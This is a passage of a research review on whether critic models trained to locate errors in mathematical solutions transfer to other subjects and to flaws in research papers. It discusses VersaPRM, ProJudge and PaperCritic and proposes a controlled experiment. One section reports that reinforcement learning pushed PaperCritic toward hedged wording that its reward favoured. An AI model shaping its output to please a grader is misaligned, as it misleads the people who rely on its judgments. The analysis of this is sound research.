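Zeng and colleagues then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. In their headline result, for law, it improved on the majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen team's mathematical PRM. A critic could therefore help in law much more than the mathematical PRM did.

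Two of their controls bear on transfer. In one, they took a PRM already trained on PRM800K and trained it further, either on the mathematics questions alone or on an equally large random sample from all the subjects. The mixed sample worked better outside mathematics, and slightly better even within it. In the other, they skipped PRM800K and trained a model only on the multi-subject data. It did worse in mathematics than a model trained on PRM800K first, but about as well in the other subjects. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematical steps labeled correct or wrong therefore made no clear difference outside mathematics, at least once the model also had labels from those subjects.

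A language model produced the multi-subject labels with the help of the right answers, and Zeng and colleagues estimate from a small check that about three-quarters of the solutions have correct labels. They also had a model plant almost 74,000 errors in correct solutions, but adding these to the training data brought no significant improvement.

Step-by-step checking may not be worthwhile even when critics are trained on labels from the right subjects. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared critics that label each step with critics that judge only the whole solution. In mathematics, a classifier trained on step labels beat one trained on final answers, but the advantage disappeared when they trained both on 14 subjects. In the multi-subject tests, critics that wrote out their reasoning did best when they judged the whole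 solution and poorly when they judged each step.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a longer solution gives a step-level critic more chances to reject a correct step, or to reject the solution for a mistake that the solver later repairs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in a step-level critic's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the error of a whole-solution critic has a fixed limit. The second is that they kept a written check as training data only if its verdicts matched the labels, which excluded many of the long solutions for step-level critics. Both problems would probably be worse for research papers, which are much longer than exam solutions and harder to label.

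Except for the ProcessBench test, all of these studies measure how often a critic helps pick a correct answer, which it can do without knowing which step is wrong.

### Step labels in science

Several tests measure whether a critic can locate errors in solutions to science problems. MR-Ben, from 2024, covers physics, other sciences, logic and medicine. In its full version, a critic must name the first wrong step, explain the error and correct it, according to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which uses MR-Ben to test PRMs. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), the critic must find the first wrong step in solutions to problems from physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logic.

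*LSR-Ben* also separates factual errors from knowledge-based ones. If John lives in New York in the problem but in London in one of the steps, that step contains a factual error, which any careful reader can catch from the text. A critic trained on mathematics should already have this skill, but its training would not teach it to recognize a knowledge-based error, such as a step with the wrong enzyme.

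*ProJudge*, by Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), shows how large this difference can be. Six experts labeled every step of 2,400 solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and assigned each wrong step one of seven error types. A critic sees the problem and its final answer, and must judge each step and name the type of any error. The table includes a hypothetical critic that accepts everything, and an open model before and after training on about 173,000 labeled solutions.

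| Critic | Steps judged correctly | Reasoning errors identified | Numerical errors identified | Knowledge errors identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 78.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 52.9% | 40.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, untrained | 25.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, trained | 84.5% | 54.0% | 22.1% | 15.1% |

Training raised the open model's accuracy by 59 points, but most of that gain only brought it level with a critic that accepts every step. The trained model beat such a critic by only six points. It still identified few knowledge errors, although its training data covered all four subjects. It may have detected some knowledge errors but assigned them to the wrong type. Ai and colleagues also found that knowledge errors are more common in chemistry and biology, so a critic trained only on mathematics would need to catch them to work well in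 those subjects.

These critics mostly judged steps in biology and chemistry more accurately than steps in mathematics and physics. *MPBench* (2025), a test of critics on problems with images, also found that scores were generally lowest in mathematics. These differences aren't good evidence that the training transfers, because the science problems may have easier errors, and in *ProJudge* critics that tend to accept steps score higher on subjects with fewer wrong steps. Ai and colleagues trained on all four subjects together, so their results can't show what the mathematical part contributed. Training on that part alone and testing on the biology steps would be a simple way to measure this.

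### Training on papers directly

No published study appears to have trained a critic on located mathematical errors and then tested it on flaws in empirical papers. In the closest work, *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to criticize papers using objections to papers and no mathematics.

One dataset contains 23,215 objections to 989 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the objections, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 labeled each one. An objection counts as valid if it relies on correct premises, and as substantial if it casts at least moderate doubt on one of the paper's main claims or on the key evidence for it.

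| Label | Share of objections |
|---|---|
| Valid and substantial | 27.1% |
| Valid but not substantial | 27.9% |
| Uncertain | 19.1% |
| Clearly invalid | 25.9% |

The model first learned to imitate the valid and substantial objections, and then went through reinforcement learning. Its reward was an F1 score combining precision, the share of its objections that are valid and substantial, with coverage, the share of the known good objections that it raises:

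reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose a paper has six known good objections. A critic raises eight, of which four are valid and substantial, and these match three of the six. Precision and coverage are both 0.5, so the reward is 0.5. If the critic had raised only one safe objection from the list, its reward would have been 0.29. If it had raised 16, of which five were good and matched four of the six, its reward would have been 0.43. Because separate models judge whether each objection is valid and substantial, a good objection that nobody had listed still counts toward precision.

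The table shows average results on 100 papers kept out of training. The last three rows come from versions trained with one part of the reward removed. The F1 scores are averages over papers, so they can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Critic | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before training | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
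| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| PaperCritic, no reward for validity | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| PaperCritic, no reward for substance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| PaperCritic, no reward for coverage | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

Claude Opus 5 raised almost three-quarters of the known good objections, but most of the objections it wrote were invalid or minor. PaperCritic raised fewer of the known good ones but was right more often. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points.

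PaperCritic's F1 depended heavily on the reward for validity. It fell to 19.7 when the researchers used an untrained model to judge validity, whose judgments had no useful correlation with GPT-5.4's. F1 was also low, at 25.7, when they credited only objections that matched a known one, presumably because this punished the critic for valid objections that were not on the list of known objections.

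Ryu and colleagues then tested the critic on other kinds of work without further training.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from Nature-family journals (F1) | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code review (F1) | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts (F1) | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories (main problem noticed) | 78% | 74% | 90% |

Imitation training made the critic worse at everything except papers, and reinforcement learning more than reversed the loss. The training method may therefore affect transfer as much as the subject does. ThinkPRM learned by imitation, so its results may understate how much training on mathematical errors can help in other subjects.

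The gain on Nature-family papers is large, and it carries over from machine learning to the physical, biological and health sciences. The evidence from the other tests is weaker. Precision barely changed in code review (from 7.7 to 8.3) or on contracts (from 13.7 to 14.7), so those gains came mostly from coverage. On the conference papers, the critic's reviews were about 50% longer after training, and longer objections have more chances to match a known one. The story test used only stories with a planted problem, so it couldn't detect false objections.

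### How far to trust the labels

PaperCritic's main weakness is that its labels come from a model, GPT-5.4. Three experts labeled 226 of the objections, and GPT-5.4's labels had an average correlation of 0.62 with theirs. If GPT-5.4 and an expert each call 27% of objections valid and substantial, that correlation means the expert would agree with about 73% of the ones GPT-5.4 picked. The experts' correlation with each other was no higher, at 0.60, so the model is about as good as one more expert. But expert judgment of an objection is a much looser standard than the first false step in a derivation.

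Averaging several experts' judgments would reduce random disagreement but wouldn't remove a bias shared by the models, and there is a hint of one. From the study's figures, GPT-5.4 rated about 52% of GPT-5.2's objections valid and substantial, but only 12% of the human reviewers'. GPT-5.2 may be a better critic, since its instructions are very different from a busy reviewer's. But GPT-5.4 may also give higher ratings to objections written the way a related model writes them. GPT-5.4 also supplied the judgments used to train the model that rewarded validity, and it graded the results. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them instead, PaperCritic still led, with 44.4 against 33.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a small trial with people, five of seven experts preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's.

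Reinforcement learning also changed how the critic worded its objections. Afterward, 72% contained the words "can you", compared with none before, and 42% contained "but it is unclear that". Objections with these phrases were more likely to count as valid. One reasonably asks for measurements showing that certain examples lie where the paper's explanation needs them to. But a question is hard to prove wrong, so the reward may encourage cautious wording as well as cautious judgment. Objections to notation and equations were much less likely to count as valid. In one, the critic proposed changing an equation to exactly what the paper already had, a mistake that more training in mathematics might have prevented.

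### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

Some faults in empirical papers resemble faults in derivations. In the eye mask study, the sign error is mathematical, and a conclusion about all adults doesn't follow from a sample of students who sleep badly. To catch either, a critic has to read closely and compare a sentence with what came before it, which is what training on first errors rewards. The small gains in physics and chemistry suggest that this habit carries over to similar material. PaperCritic's gains on contracts suggest that habits of criticism can sometimes carry over to less similar material too.

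Training on mathematics can also teach a critic restraint. A mathematical critic receives its full reward for passing a correct solution, so it gets practice in finding nothing wrong. PaperCritic gets no such practice, because its reward depends on covering known objections, and a critic that raises no objections receives nothing. Critics of papers badly need restraint, since they raise many false objections to equations in published papers.

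The same restraint could do harm, though. A critic that has learned to pass any text whose steps are all valid may pass a study that lacks a control group. Training on mathematical labels gives it no practice in asking what an author should have done. It can use the theorem to work out what a proof is missing, but to notice a missing control it has to know what else could have caused the result.

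Finding a wrong step in another subject takes knowledge of that subject, which training on mathematics doesn't supply and may reduce. When Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 subjects, a process reward model that started from a Qwen model specialized in mathematics did worse than one that started from a general Llama model. They attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge.

Ordinary step labels also don't teach a critic to judge how much an error matters, because they treat an arithmetic slip and a fatal gap alike. About half of the valid objections in the *PaperCritic* data raised only minor or negligible concerns, and a critic that reported all of them would be accurate but tedious to read. Kong and colleagues' labels, which separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, would teach a critic something about severity, but judging whether a flaw is fatal to a proof has little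 to do with judging whether a sample is too small.

On this evidence, training on located mathematical errors probably helps with faults a reader can check from a paper's text alone, such as wrong equations, conflicting numbers and some conclusions that go beyond the data. There is little reason to expect it to help with missing controls or weak measurements.

### An experiment that would settle it

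The experiment would train six copies of one general model in different ways. All six would use the same amount of computing, and those trained on solutions would get the same share of wrong ones.

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows the starting level |
| Solving the mathematical problems | Shows the effect of practice in mathematics |
| Judging solutions, with a reward for the verdict | Shows the effect of detecting errors without locating them |
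| Judging solutions, with a reward for the first wrong step | Tests the effect of located errors |
| The same, but with each error label moved to a random step | Shows the effect of learning the format and the balance of verdicts |
| Criticizing papers, as PaperCritic does | Shows what direct training achieves |

The most important comparison is between the critics trained on true error locations and those trained on random ones. Both would learn to finish a check, to name a step, and to object about equally often, so any difference in their performance on papers would have to come from training on the true locations. None of the transfer studies above includes this control.

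Every critic should get the same prompt, and it should ask for errors. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked for a review, but did better when asked specifically for errors. Otherwise, a critic trained to find errors might score higher only because it responds to a vague prompt by looking for them.

The test papers should be too recent for the model to have read about their flaws. They should include natural errors as well as planted ones, and the researchers should report separate results for wrong equations, conflicting numbers, overstated conclusions, missing controls and unsuitable measurements. An average could hide a large gain on equations and a loss on controls. A critic should get credit for finding a fault only if it gives the right reason, and the researchers should compare critics at the same number of objections per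 paper, so that none can score higher by objecting more.

Researchers should also keep some types of mathematical error out of the training data and test the critic on them. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests critics on linear equations, proposes this to tell whether a model has learned to check steps in general or only to recognize the kinds of error it has seen. If the critic fails on new types of error within mathematics, there is little point in testing for transfer to medicine. The study also warns against reading much into small differences from a single training run, so each version would need to be trained several times.

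Researchers could feasibly plant enough errors for this test. If two critics get different results on 30% of the faults, the researchers would need about 230 faults of one type for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Xi and colleagues have already planted 713 errors in machine learning papers. Natural faults in experimental design are much scarcer, and SPOT, the collection of errors that authors admitted, includes only two.

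Most of the work would be judging whether objections are false. If each of the six critics raised eight objections to each of 100 papers without planted errors, experts would have 4,800 objections to judge. At ten minutes each, that would take 800 hours, not counting second readings to check the first verdicts.
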